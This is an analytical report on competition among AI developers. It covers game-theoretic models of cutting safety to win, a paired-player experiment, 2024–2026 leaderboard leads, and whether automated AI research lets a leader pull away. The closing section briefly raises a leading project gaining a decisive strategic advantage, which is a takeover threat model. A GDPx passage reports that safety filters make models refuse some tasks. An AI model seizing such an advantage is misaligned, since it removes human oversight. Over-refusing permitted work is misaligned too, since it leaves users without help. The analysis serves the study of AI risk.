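A therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than e. In the example, the more capable developer still wins, but B's threat raises the risk of disaster from zero to 60 percent. A lead of 0.4 would reduce the risk to 20 percent, and a lead of 0.5 would remove it.

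The scores also no longer show A's lead in capability. B ends up with a safety level of 0.2, which makes their scores equal, although A is as far ahead as before.

A does not always gain by responding to B. If A could bind itself to full precautions, B would win with safety just under 0.8, and the risk would be about 20 percent instead of 60. A would be no worse off, because its expected payoff would still be 0.4, half of 0.8. With a lead smaller than 0.2, A would do better to let B win. But the promise would be hard to keep, because once B had settled on 0.8, A could win with safety of 0.99.

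A minimum standard would limit the undercutting. If nobody could choose safety below 0.3, A could raise its own safety from 0.4 to 0.5 without fear of being overtaken. But developers might respond by racing harder in other ways. Gan calculates that if three companies each had to use 25 percent of their computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The companies would also raise the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it sets no limit on speed.

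### More rivals and more information

When capabilities are drawn from a uniform distribution, the average lead is μ/(n + 1), so adding rivals leaves the most capable developer less room for precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for developers that know less.

If developers do not know even their own capability, they all choose the same safety level, s. A developer that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. But if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n with n developers, the cut only adds ε to the danger. The gain and the added danger balance when s = μ/(en). With more rivals, each developer is less likely to win, so its own safety level is less likely to matter and it chooses a lower one.

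If each developer knows only its own capability, it chooses safety of c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Less capable developers then choose less safety, but not so little that they overtake more capable ones. The most capable developer wins in all three cases.

The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, when enmity is 0.5.

| What developers know | 2 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
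|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, μ = 1 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Own capability, μ = 1 | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| All capabilities, μ = 1 | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| Nothing, μ = 4 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Own capability, μ = 4 | 5% | 4% | 34% |
| All capabilities, μ = 4 | 12% | 27% | 44% |

Extra developers usually increase the risk, but they can reduce it when developers know only their own capability and μ is large. Only developers of low capability then take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a winner of low capability. At this level of enmity, five developers are safer than two once μ exceeds about 3.8, but the risk is then only about 5 percent in either case. With ten developers and μ = 4, the risk is much higher.

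The race is always at least as safe when developers know nobody's capability, including their own, as when they know more. If they already know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' can raise or lower the risk. With two developers and enmity of 0.5, making capabilities public lowers the risk if μ is below about 1.7 and raises it otherwise. When μ is large, a developer that knows only its own capability is probably capable enough to feel safe, but it would learn of any close rival if capabilities were public.

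The effect of extra rivals also depends on the assumption that capabilities are uniformly distributed. The rule s = Δ/e holds for any distribution, so with public information the number of rivals affects risk only by changing the lead. If capabilities followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the lead would not shrink as developers joined, and the risk at enmity of 0.5 would be 21 percent whether there were two developers or 100. With a Pareto distribution, extra rivals would make the race safer.

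### Why a third developer might make the others more careful

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached a different conclusion about extra rivals. In the model, each developer decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but if any developer loosens them past an unknown limit, a catastrophe kills everyone. The risk to all of them therefore depends on the developer with the loosest restrictions.

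Any developer more careful than the most reckless one will loosen its restrictions, because doing so doesn't add to the danger. They all end up equally reckless, so none gains an advantage. How reckless they become depends only on the developer that most wants to win. Complete recklessness is always one possible outcome, since no developer gains by being careful alone, but there may also be safer ones, and Polborn's results concern the safest.

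A single developer would have no reason to take any risk. A second developer creates the danger, and further ones reduce it, provided that no developer values victory more than it fears catastrophe. With many rivals, a small cut in a developer's safety work is less likely to decide whether it wins. The main downside is a catastrophe, which is just as fatal to the developer however many rivals it has.

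The two models differ in whose carelessness causes the disaster. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's does. Putting that assumption into Polborn's model reverses the effect of extra rivals. Let π be the value of winning relative to the harm of a catastrophe, and let α measure how strongly looser restrictions improve a developer's chance of winning. If danger rises in proportion to looseness, the odds of catastrophe with N developers are

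most reckless developer sets the danger: απ(N − 1) ÷ [N(N + π)]

only the winner sets the danger: απ(N − 1) ÷ [N(1 + π)]

The first formula is Polborn's, and the second comes from repeating the same steps with the changed assumption. The table converts the odds into probabilities, using π = 0.1 and α = 3 from one of Polborn's examples.

| Who sets the danger | 2 developers | 3 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
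|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most reckless developer | 6.7% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Only the winner | 12.0% | 15.4% | 17.9% | 19.7% |

If only the winner can cause a catastrophe, a developer's carelessness does harm only when that developer wins. Each developer is less likely to win as more rivals join, so it has less reason to be careful. If the risk of catastrophe instead depends on the most reckless developer, that developer's carelessness endangers it even when it loses.

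Polborn's formula somewhat overstates the benefit of extra rivals, because it tests only whether a developer gains by loosening its restrictions slightly. In a field of ten, each developer starts with a small chance of winning and may gain more by loosening them a lot. Preventing this requires a higher starting level of danger, which raises the probability for ten developers from 2.6 to 3.4 percent, though the probability still falls as rivals join.

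Several companies already offer models close to the best, and a runner-up's model could cause a disaster too. That favors Polborn's assumption, unless the first very powerful AI ends the competition. But the danger probably depends on more than the most reckless developer. If ten developers each take an independent 1 percent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one is almost 10 percent.

Gan examines a case of this kind, in which every added company brings its own danger. With Gan's numbers, the prize gives each company the strongest incentive to race when there are three companies, and a weaker one when there are more. Total risk still rises with each added company, from one to five, so the field can become more dangerous even as each developer becomes more careful.

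*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a rival's catastrophe would hurt a firm just as much if it had dropped out, so it might as well try to win.

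### When luck helps the follower

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the tiniest advantage in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption for races between two players. If one player's score exceeds the other's by d, its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−md))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A lead of 0.2 points gives a 77 percent chance of winning if m is 6 and a 95 percent chance if m is 15. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one. At lower values of m, a less capable player can win, and cutting safety improves its chances but doesn't guarantee victory.

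When the players' capabilities are made public, players who learn that they are far apart compete less, because the follower has little hope and the leader feels secure. If they learn that they are close, they cut safety to get ahead. The first effect matters more when races are less decisive, so public knowledge can make everyone better off. In an example from the 2022 draft of the study, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6. The race is still at least as safe as in either case if the players do not know even their own capabilities.

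The draft also covers races in which the loser's carelessness can contribute to a disaster. This makes the race more dangerous, partly because each player relies on the other's precautions. If neither knows its own capability, enmity is 0.9, and the two players' safety levels count equally, each chooses 55 percent as much safety as it would if only the winner's level counted. This figure assumes that it would have chosen less than full safety in that case. Developers in Polborn's model cannot rely on one another this way, because one developer's care does not offset another's recklessness.

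A larger lead does not always make a race safer. According to Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of that model, a larger gap lowers the risk of disaster when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A very hostile follower that is far behind may risk disaster rather than accept certain defeat.

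### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

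A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, but losers faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 percent or 90 percent, and the two groups differed by only 0.027 standard deviations. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Safe more often at the higher risk. Players' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices.

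The researchers added the 10 percent group later. Its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than the other groups.

The rules may explain why raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made so little difference. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average under these rules, and one player always chooses Safe. If the other does the same, each earns 59 units. If the other chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize at little risk under either maximum, earning about 103 units on average when the maximum is 60 percent and 99 when it is 90 percent.

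The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players copied their opponents. When a player at an average position in the race had just chosen Safe, the odds that they would choose Unsafe next were about 80 percent higher if the opponent had chosen Unsafe than if the opponent had also chosen Safe.

Falling behind had a weaker association with unsafe choices. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.11). After a player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, each step behind instead lowered the odds by about 16 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations do not establish causes, so their study's title claims more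 than the data support.

The experiment also cannot show whether a less capable developer would overtake a better one, because the players were equally capable and could win only by choosing Unsafe more often than their opponent. The risk from choosing Unsafe fell only on the player who chose it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

A follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), had AI models play races with three, four or five players. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. Another, GPT-5.4-nano, chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model became steadily more or less careful as players were added, and changing the number of players also changed the payoffs. A third model, tested on its understanding of the game, recalled the rules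 correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22 percent of the time. Choices by AI models in this game are therefore weak evidence of how companies would respond to an extra rival.

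## How close is the race between AI developers in late 2026?

The real race is harder to score than the ones in these models and experiments, which have simple rules and clear winners. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level on most broad measures of capability, Google is not far behind, and the best open-weight models trail by about three to six months. Since early 2024, the lead has usually been a few months of progress or less.

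### Who has led since 2024?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI publishes each model's score and release date, so anyone can work out which developers were first and second on a given day. The table uses each developer's best released model. The rows up to June 2026 use the scores as they stood on September 1, 2026, and the last two rows use later scores.

| From | Leader (model) | Runner-up | Lead in points | Time in front |
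|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 29, 2024 | Anthropic (Claude 3 Opus) | OpenAI | 0.3 | 6 weeks |
| April 9, 2024 | OpenAI (GPT-4 Turbo) | Anthropic | 1.1 | 10 weeks |
| June 20, 2024 | Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | OpenAI | 1.2 | 12 weeks |
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI (o1-mini) | Anthropic | 6.6 | 29 weeks |
| March 31, 2025 | Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | OpenAI | 2.0 | 2 weeks |
| April 16, 2025 | OpenAI (o3) | Google | 2.4 | 31 weeks |
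| November 18, 2025 | Google (Gemini 3 Pro) | OpenAI | 2.8 | 3 weeks |
| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI (GPT-5.2 Pro) | Google | 2.0 | 26 weeks |
| June 9, 2026 | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5) | OpenAI | 0.8 | 12 weeks |
| Early September 2026 | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Anthropic | 2 | 10 weeks, partly tied |
| November 9, 2026 | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) | OpenAI | 5 | about a week |

The lead changed hands 11 times, or once every 14 weeks on average, which is less often than the monthly changes Arbel and Tokson saw on leaderboards. Only three developers ever led, and OpenAI led most of the time, including on 94 percent of days between September 12, 2024 and June 9, 2026.

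OpenAI stayed in front with small leads. From September 2024 to the end of August 2026, the gap between the best developer and the second best ranged from 0.6 to 7.5 points. It averaged 2.7 points overall, 2.9 in the first year and 2.6 in the second. The best score rose by about 14 points a year, so the average lead was equivalent to a little over two months of progress.

Some of these leads may be measurement error. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval is 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. If the errors were independent, two equally good models would appear about 2 points apart on average, and the chance that Fable 5 was the better model would be only about 61 percent. The errors are probably partly shared, which would make the comparison more reliable than that.

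Published scores also change later. The news site ProPakistani reported Fable 5's lead in June as 161 to 160, but the September data give 162.5 to 161.7. The September scores rank Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fourth at its release in November 2025, while a later Epoch AI page, *Claude Opus 4.5*, ranks it second at release. The same page shows that about a year later it had fallen to 65th out of 248 models.

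A time lead can be misleading, as the most recent change of leader shows. Epoch AI scored Fable 5.2 at 174 when it came out on November 9, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's best score had been rising by nearly 16 points a year, so the 5-point gap was a lead of just under four months. But by November 17 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

OpenAI must have been working on the new model well before November 9, because it could not have done four months of work in eight days. On that date, only OpenAI's public score was 5 points behind.

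### Is the field getting more crowded?

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) is the most detailed study of the whole field. It uses ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of the votes between them. The data cover 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026, with separate ratings for eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

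From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth fell by 53 percent, the gap to the 20th by 61 percent, and the gap to the 50th by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4, so the crowding did not come only from a few companies releasing more models.

People also spread their use more widely across developers. Raman and colleagues studied OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models. They calculated how many equally popular developers would produce the same concentration of use. That number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Models within 150 points of the leader received 70 percent of the traffic, so a developer close to the top can win many customers without being first.

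The gap between the first and tenth models measures how spread out the top models are, not how far the leading developer is ahead of its closest rival. On Epoch AI's index on September 1, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made the top eight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was ninth, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was tenth. Anthropic's best model was 5.4 points ahead of the tenth model but only 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's best. If OpenAI had released two more versions of its best model, the gap to the tenth model would have shrunk without any rival improving.

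Crowding also depends on the scale used to measure it. The next table repeats the comparison with Epoch AI's index, and the result differs from LM Arena's.

| Epoch Capabilities Index | July 31, 2024 | September 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between first and second developer | 1.0 points | 0.8 points |
| Gap between first and tenth model | 4.0 points | 5.4 points |
| Time since the best score passed the tenth model's | 17 months | 6 months |

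On this index, the tenth-ranked model trailed the leader by more points in 2026 than in 2024, but by much less time. The best score rose about 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared and about 14 a year afterward, so each point now takes less than half as long. LM Arena's ratings may also converge even if the models' abilities don't, because voters may be unable to tell which model is more capable when both answers are good.

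### Do trailing developers catch up?

Raman and colleagues also tested whether developers improve most where they are furthest behind. Each time a developer replaced its top-rated model, they recorded how far the old model had trailed the best rival in each category and how much the new one improved. The data contain 106 such replacements by 12 developers.

A gap 10 points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement, after accounting for each developer's usual progress in a category and the category's overall progress that quarter. The relationship was positive for ten of the 12 developers. It was stronger in 2026 (8.5 points) than in 2025 (4.6 points).

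Chance errors in the ratings could create this pattern, an effect called regression to the mean. If a model gets unlucky votes, its rating is too low, so it appears further behind than it is, and its replacement appears to have improved more than it did. To measure this effect, Raman and colleagues split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and rated the same models separately on each half. The models were identical, so any "improvement" from one half to the other had to be chance.

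In this test, a 10-point larger gap was associated with only 1 point of false improvement. Errors in the votes are therefore too small to explain most of the 4.8 points. This check is rough because the votes came from only four months of 2025 and covered three of the eight categories.

A different kind of luck could still explain much of the result. If only luck mattered, each new AI model would be a fresh draw, and a developer whose last model turned out badly would usually do better next time without trying any harder. In the data, a developer's strengths seem to carry over partly. When its old model was 10 points stronger in a category than usual, its next model was only 3.6 points stronger. Copying rivals' ideas or working harder on weak categories could produce the same pattern, and the study provides no way to separate these explanations. It also doesn't show that leaderboards cause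 convergence, because competition and the technology developed together.

The study includes a theory of when gaps would vanish. In its simplest form, a follower must improve in each period by at least a fixed share, β, of its distance from the leader. Suppose the gap is 40 points and β is 0.25. The follower gains 10 points, and if the leader doesn't improve, the gap falls to 30, then 22.5, and eventually almost to zero. If the leader instead gains 5 points every period, the gap stops shrinking at 20 points, much as the lead settles at a stable size in Gan's model of borrowing.

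Raman and colleagues therefore need a second condition, that extra investment eventually brings almost no improvement, so that the leader slows to a halt. They argue that these diminishing returns also help followers, who have more easy improvements left to make. The best scores on Epoch AI's index don't show diminishing returns, since they rose in nearly a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026. As long as that continues, catching up can keep leads small without eliminating them.

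### Different tests, different leaders

Developers have lasting strengths and weaknesses. In the LM Arena data, OpenAI and Anthropic were relatively strong at following instructions, while Google and Meta were relatively strong at creative writing and weaker at coding and mathematics. The choice of test can therefore change who leads and by how much. The table compares the two most capable models of November 2026.

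| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | roughly tied | roughly tied |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | first | second |
| Epoch AI's own work tasks | 82% | 65% |
| GDPx, difficult professional tasks | 16.4% | 19.3% |
| Building interactive 3D scenes | 1,271 | 1,318 |
| Planning and acting as a robot | 75 | 79 |

The second, fifth and sixth rows come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). On the company's overall index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On its index of coding agents, GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra.

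The widest gap is on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do themselves, such as designing graphics and planning research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points, although neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported a tie at 65 percent between the two companies' previous best models. Anthropic thus opened a large lead on these tasks while the two companies remained level on the broader index. The October test had only 11 tasks, so a few results could change the average a lot.

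The order is reversed on GDPx, a test of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts OpenAI first by 2.9 points, equivalent to about six tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon came fifth with 10.9 percent, so Google was much further behind than on Artificial Analysis's index.

In September, Epoch AI's index put GPT-6 Astra 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, while Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it 5 points behind. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch AI's index but scored 164 on software engineering, against 167 for Fable 5.1. Giving mathematics more weight relative to software engineering therefore favors OpenAI over Anthropic.

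### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

Estimates of the lag for models with public weights range from about two months to more than six. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, which is designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score. The fourth row of the table applies the same method to Epoch AI's scores.

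| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index, on the day the weights came out | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 64 days |
| Progress Index, on December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Progress Index, on December 3, 2026 | Ergo (Amazon, US) | 177 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, on September 1, 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | 180 days |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity comparison, October 2026 | Best open-weight model | 6–7 months |

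Part of the difference comes from when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Kimi's weights were released. The lag had grown to 93 days 29 days later. In between, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which raised the best score to 368, against Kimi's 337, but a backward-looking lag does not reflect that increase. Kimi K3's 180-day lag likewise includes 47 days after its release.

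Small differences in score can also produce large differences in measured lag. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind on the Progress Index, measured from the release of OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored above those models but below o1, which OpenAI had released in December, so its lag was only 34 days. Closed models set new records every month or two, so a fraction of a point can change which record a follower is compared with.

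The lag also varies by subject. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a lag in cybersecurity that is longer than the four-month average Epoch AI found on its general index earlier in the year. This may be because followers are concentrating on the abilities that widely used tests measure.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against measuring the gap between open and closed models as a single continuous lag. It divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. At the start of each era, one company pulls ahead with an advance, and the others then work out how it did so. In each new era, open-weight models matched the era's first closed model in half the time it had taken in the era before. But closed developers keep improving their models, so a follower can match each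 breakthrough sooner than the last and still be months behind the current leader.

American open-weight models lag too, although the lag is often described as one between China and the United States. In Raschka's comparison, the leading American open-weight model was about three months further behind than the leading Chinese one. On Epoch AI's September scores, the best models from two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Alibaba, and two American ones, Google and xAI, were within 1.2 points of one another and 5 to 6 points behind the leader.

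### Do developers react to one another?

Rival releases often come close together. In November 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 set a record on LM Arena. Google's Gemini 3 broke it within a day, according to Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days after that. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released leading models. In September, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out within days of each other.

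Rival AI developers sometimes release models on the same day. Some may do so deliberately, but the overall pattern is weak evidence that they do. From January to August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta released models that appear in Epoch AI's table on 26 occasions in all. Two of them released models on the same day three times. The companies strongly prefer Tuesdays and Thursdays, and if each had chosen its dates at random while keeping to its usual weekdays, there would have been about two shared dates on average.

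OpenAI has usually regained the lead quickly after losing it. It released a model that put it back ahead of Google after 16 days in April 2025, and another after 23 days in December 2025. Training a large model takes months, so OpenAI must have started both models long before it was overtaken, and could at most have released them earlier in response. Even that is uncertain, because OpenAI also released record-setting models 28 and 49 days apart in early 2026, when nobody had overtaken it.

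Another calculation by Raman and colleagues comes closest to directly testing how developers react to rivals. They compared developers whose old models were equally strong in a category, and asked whether the next model was better there when the best rival was stronger. They found no sign of this. A rival 10 points stronger was associated with a new model 0.8 points weaker, with a margin of error from about 3 points weaker to 1.5 points stronger. This is evidence against a strong speed-up aimed at rivals' best categories. It can't rule out a general speed-up, because the calculation removes any change that affected all developers in the same quarter.

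Developers that fell behind responded in different ways. Meta's best model was 12 points behind the leader in April 2025, and the company had no new model in Epoch AI's table for a year. Its next model, Muse Spark, was 6 points behind when it appeared. Google slipped from 2 points behind in February 2026 to 8 in June. By October its Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Fable 5.1, and Mantell and Stewart described Google as closer to the front than at any time since February. Kan and colleagues admit they were wrong to predict the demise of Google's Gemini models earlier in the year.

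By contrast, the French company Mistral fell further behind. Its best model was 2.5 points behind the leader in July 2024, but the one it released in April 2026 was 19 points behind. Mistral has much less money than Google or Meta, so these cases fit the evidence from programming contests, where strong competitors kept going and weaker ones fell back. But three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and most of Mistral's recent models in the table are small or medium-sized and were not built to lead.

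None of these scores measures how much effort a company made. Spending would be a better guide, but the totals that large companies publish also include computing power for customers and other products. They do not show whether a company raised or cut its spending on new models because it had fallen behind.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a model in Epoch AI's table for August 2026, while Alibaba, Meta, xAI, Google and DeepSeek all do. The best score also did not rise for 84 days after June 9, the longest pause since early 2025. This looked like a slowdown among the leaders, but neither company's gap between releases was unusually long. OpenAI's lasted about 56 days, from July 9 to the release of GPT-6 Astra, and its previous gap was 65 days.

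There is another explanation in OpenAI's case. The review *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable* reports that OpenAI spent weeks publicizing Astra's results in mathematics while explaining that the model's skill at hacking required stronger safeguards. At the time, OpenAI was narrowly behind Anthropic and had a model that would put it back in the lead. In the safety races described earlier, a developer in that position cuts its precautions to win. OpenAI seems to have accepted a delay instead, although announcing the results early may have brought it some of the benefits of a release.

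### What public scores miss

Companies use their best models before the public can. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported in early November 2026 that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 conjecture in quantum computing. Suppose two companies have equally good public models, but one company's internal model is three months ahead of its public model and the other's is only one month ahead. The first company then leads by about two months, and no public index would show it.

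Tests also can't show how far ahead a developer is once its scores get close to the maximum. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, 99.9 percent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench. A very hard test avoids this problem for a while. The best score on GDPx was 12 percent when the test came out on November 1, and it rose to 19.3 percent in less than four weeks.

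Safety filters lower the GDPx totals of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra by stopping them from attempting some of the tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking without those subjects. They think Google's best result in biology is probably due to its models refusing less often. A refusal is as bad as a failure for a customer, but counting it as one is misleading when comparing which company has the most capable technology.

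Published scores usually come from the most expensive setting and give little indication of how much computing power each answer needed. In September, GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's coding index at less than half the cost per task. By November, OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on the overall index at about 15 percent of the cost. For the same money, a company could run the smaller model on more than six times as many tasks, but a chart of scores would show the two models as level.

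AI developers differ far more in computing power than in their models' scores. A company with ten times as many chips as a rival can run about ten times as many copies of an equally good model, or test many more ideas for the next one. Moonshot's models may be three months behind Anthropic's on an index, but the index does not show how long Moonshot would need to match the amount of work Anthropic's models can do.

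## Can the leader pull away once AI does AI research?

Developers already use their best models to help build the next ones. If better models make research faster, the developer in front benefits first, and some people expect a lead of a few months to grow until nobody can close it. Faster progress makes the same lead in time a larger lead in capability, but lengthening the lead in time is much harder.

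### What is a three-month lead worth?

This calculation needs a measure that can double, such as how much research a developer's models can do in a day, because doubling a score on an index has no clear meaning. If that amount doubles every year, the models of a developer with a three-month lead can do 2^(3/12) ≈ 1.19 times as much research a day as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead lets them do 2³ = 8 times as much.

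| Capability doubles every | Three-month lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 4,096 times |

In a 2025 paper for the research organization Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied how much automation could speed up AI research. According to Sytsma, they found that recent progress in AI software was equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months, and that automating AI research could plausibly make it three to six times as fast. Each doubling would then take one or two months. A leader three months ahead would go from having 1.4 times the runner-up's capability to having between 2.8 and 8 times, even if its lead stayed at three months.

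Progress might also keep accelerating. If every doubling of capability doubles the speed of research, each doubling takes less time than the last as long as it needs less than twice as much work. For example, the first doubling might take developer A 12 months, the second six and the third three, with developer B following the same path three months behind.

| Months from start | A's capability | B's capability | A's advantage | Time lead |
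|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 times | 3 months |
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.25 times | 3 months |
| 18 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 times | 3 months |
| 21 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2 times | 3 months |
| 22.5 | 16.0 | 5.3 | 3 times | 3 months |

A's time lead grows only if B takes longer than A did to get from one level of capability to the next. B therefore has to be slower even with equally good models, perhaps because it has fewer chips or because A's early progress drew on ideas that B cannot get. A's better models make it faster today, but that isn't enough to increase its lead, because B will have equally good ones in three months.

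Rapid acceleration also limits how much the time lead can grow. If B needs 10 percent longer than A for every doubling, it loses 1.2 months on the first, 0.6 on the second and 0.3 on the third. The total loss never exceeds 2.4 months, however many doublings follow, so A's time lead stays below five and a half months.

### What if everyone speeds up?

When rivals accelerate together, the leader can keep the same lead in time or in capability, but not both. In the earlier example, A scores 120 on an index, B scores 110 and each gains 20 points a year. The table shows their positions a year later if AI doubles the speed of research in different ways.

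| Who speeds up | Capability lead after a year | Time lead after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 points | 6 months |
| Each developer, when its own model reaches 120 | 20 points | 6 months |
| Both developers today | 10 points | 3 months |
| Only A | 30 points | 18 months |

The second row applies if each developer relies on its own models for research, so that A speeds up at once and B six months later. The third row applies if both can use the same tool. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that write code, so a follower may be able to use the leader's latest released model in its own research. The leader then has the tool to itself only from when its staff start using it until it goes on sale.

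Even a short period of exclusive use may help the leader. Mink argues in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access and large budgets for running models could add to a lead. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users of coding agents at OpenAI already run up bills of $23,000 a day. A follower with less money could buy access to the same model and still get much less research out of it.

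Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an earlier acceleration across the whole field, at roughly the time reasoning models appeared. In the half-year before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, the leading developer was about 1 point ahead, or two months at the old pace of 6 points a year. Since then it has been 2.7 points ahead on average, or a little over two months at the new pace of 14 points a year. The lead grew in points but hardly changed in months, as in the second row. However, the earlier period is short, and that acceleration came from a new kind of model. Automated research might be harder for rivals to copy.

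### Could the leader take over?

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a decisive strategic advantage is more likely if the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability is fast. If the transition takes days or weeks, the leading project will probably complete it before the next one begins. If it takes decades, many projects will be going through it at once. If it takes months or years, either outcome is possible.

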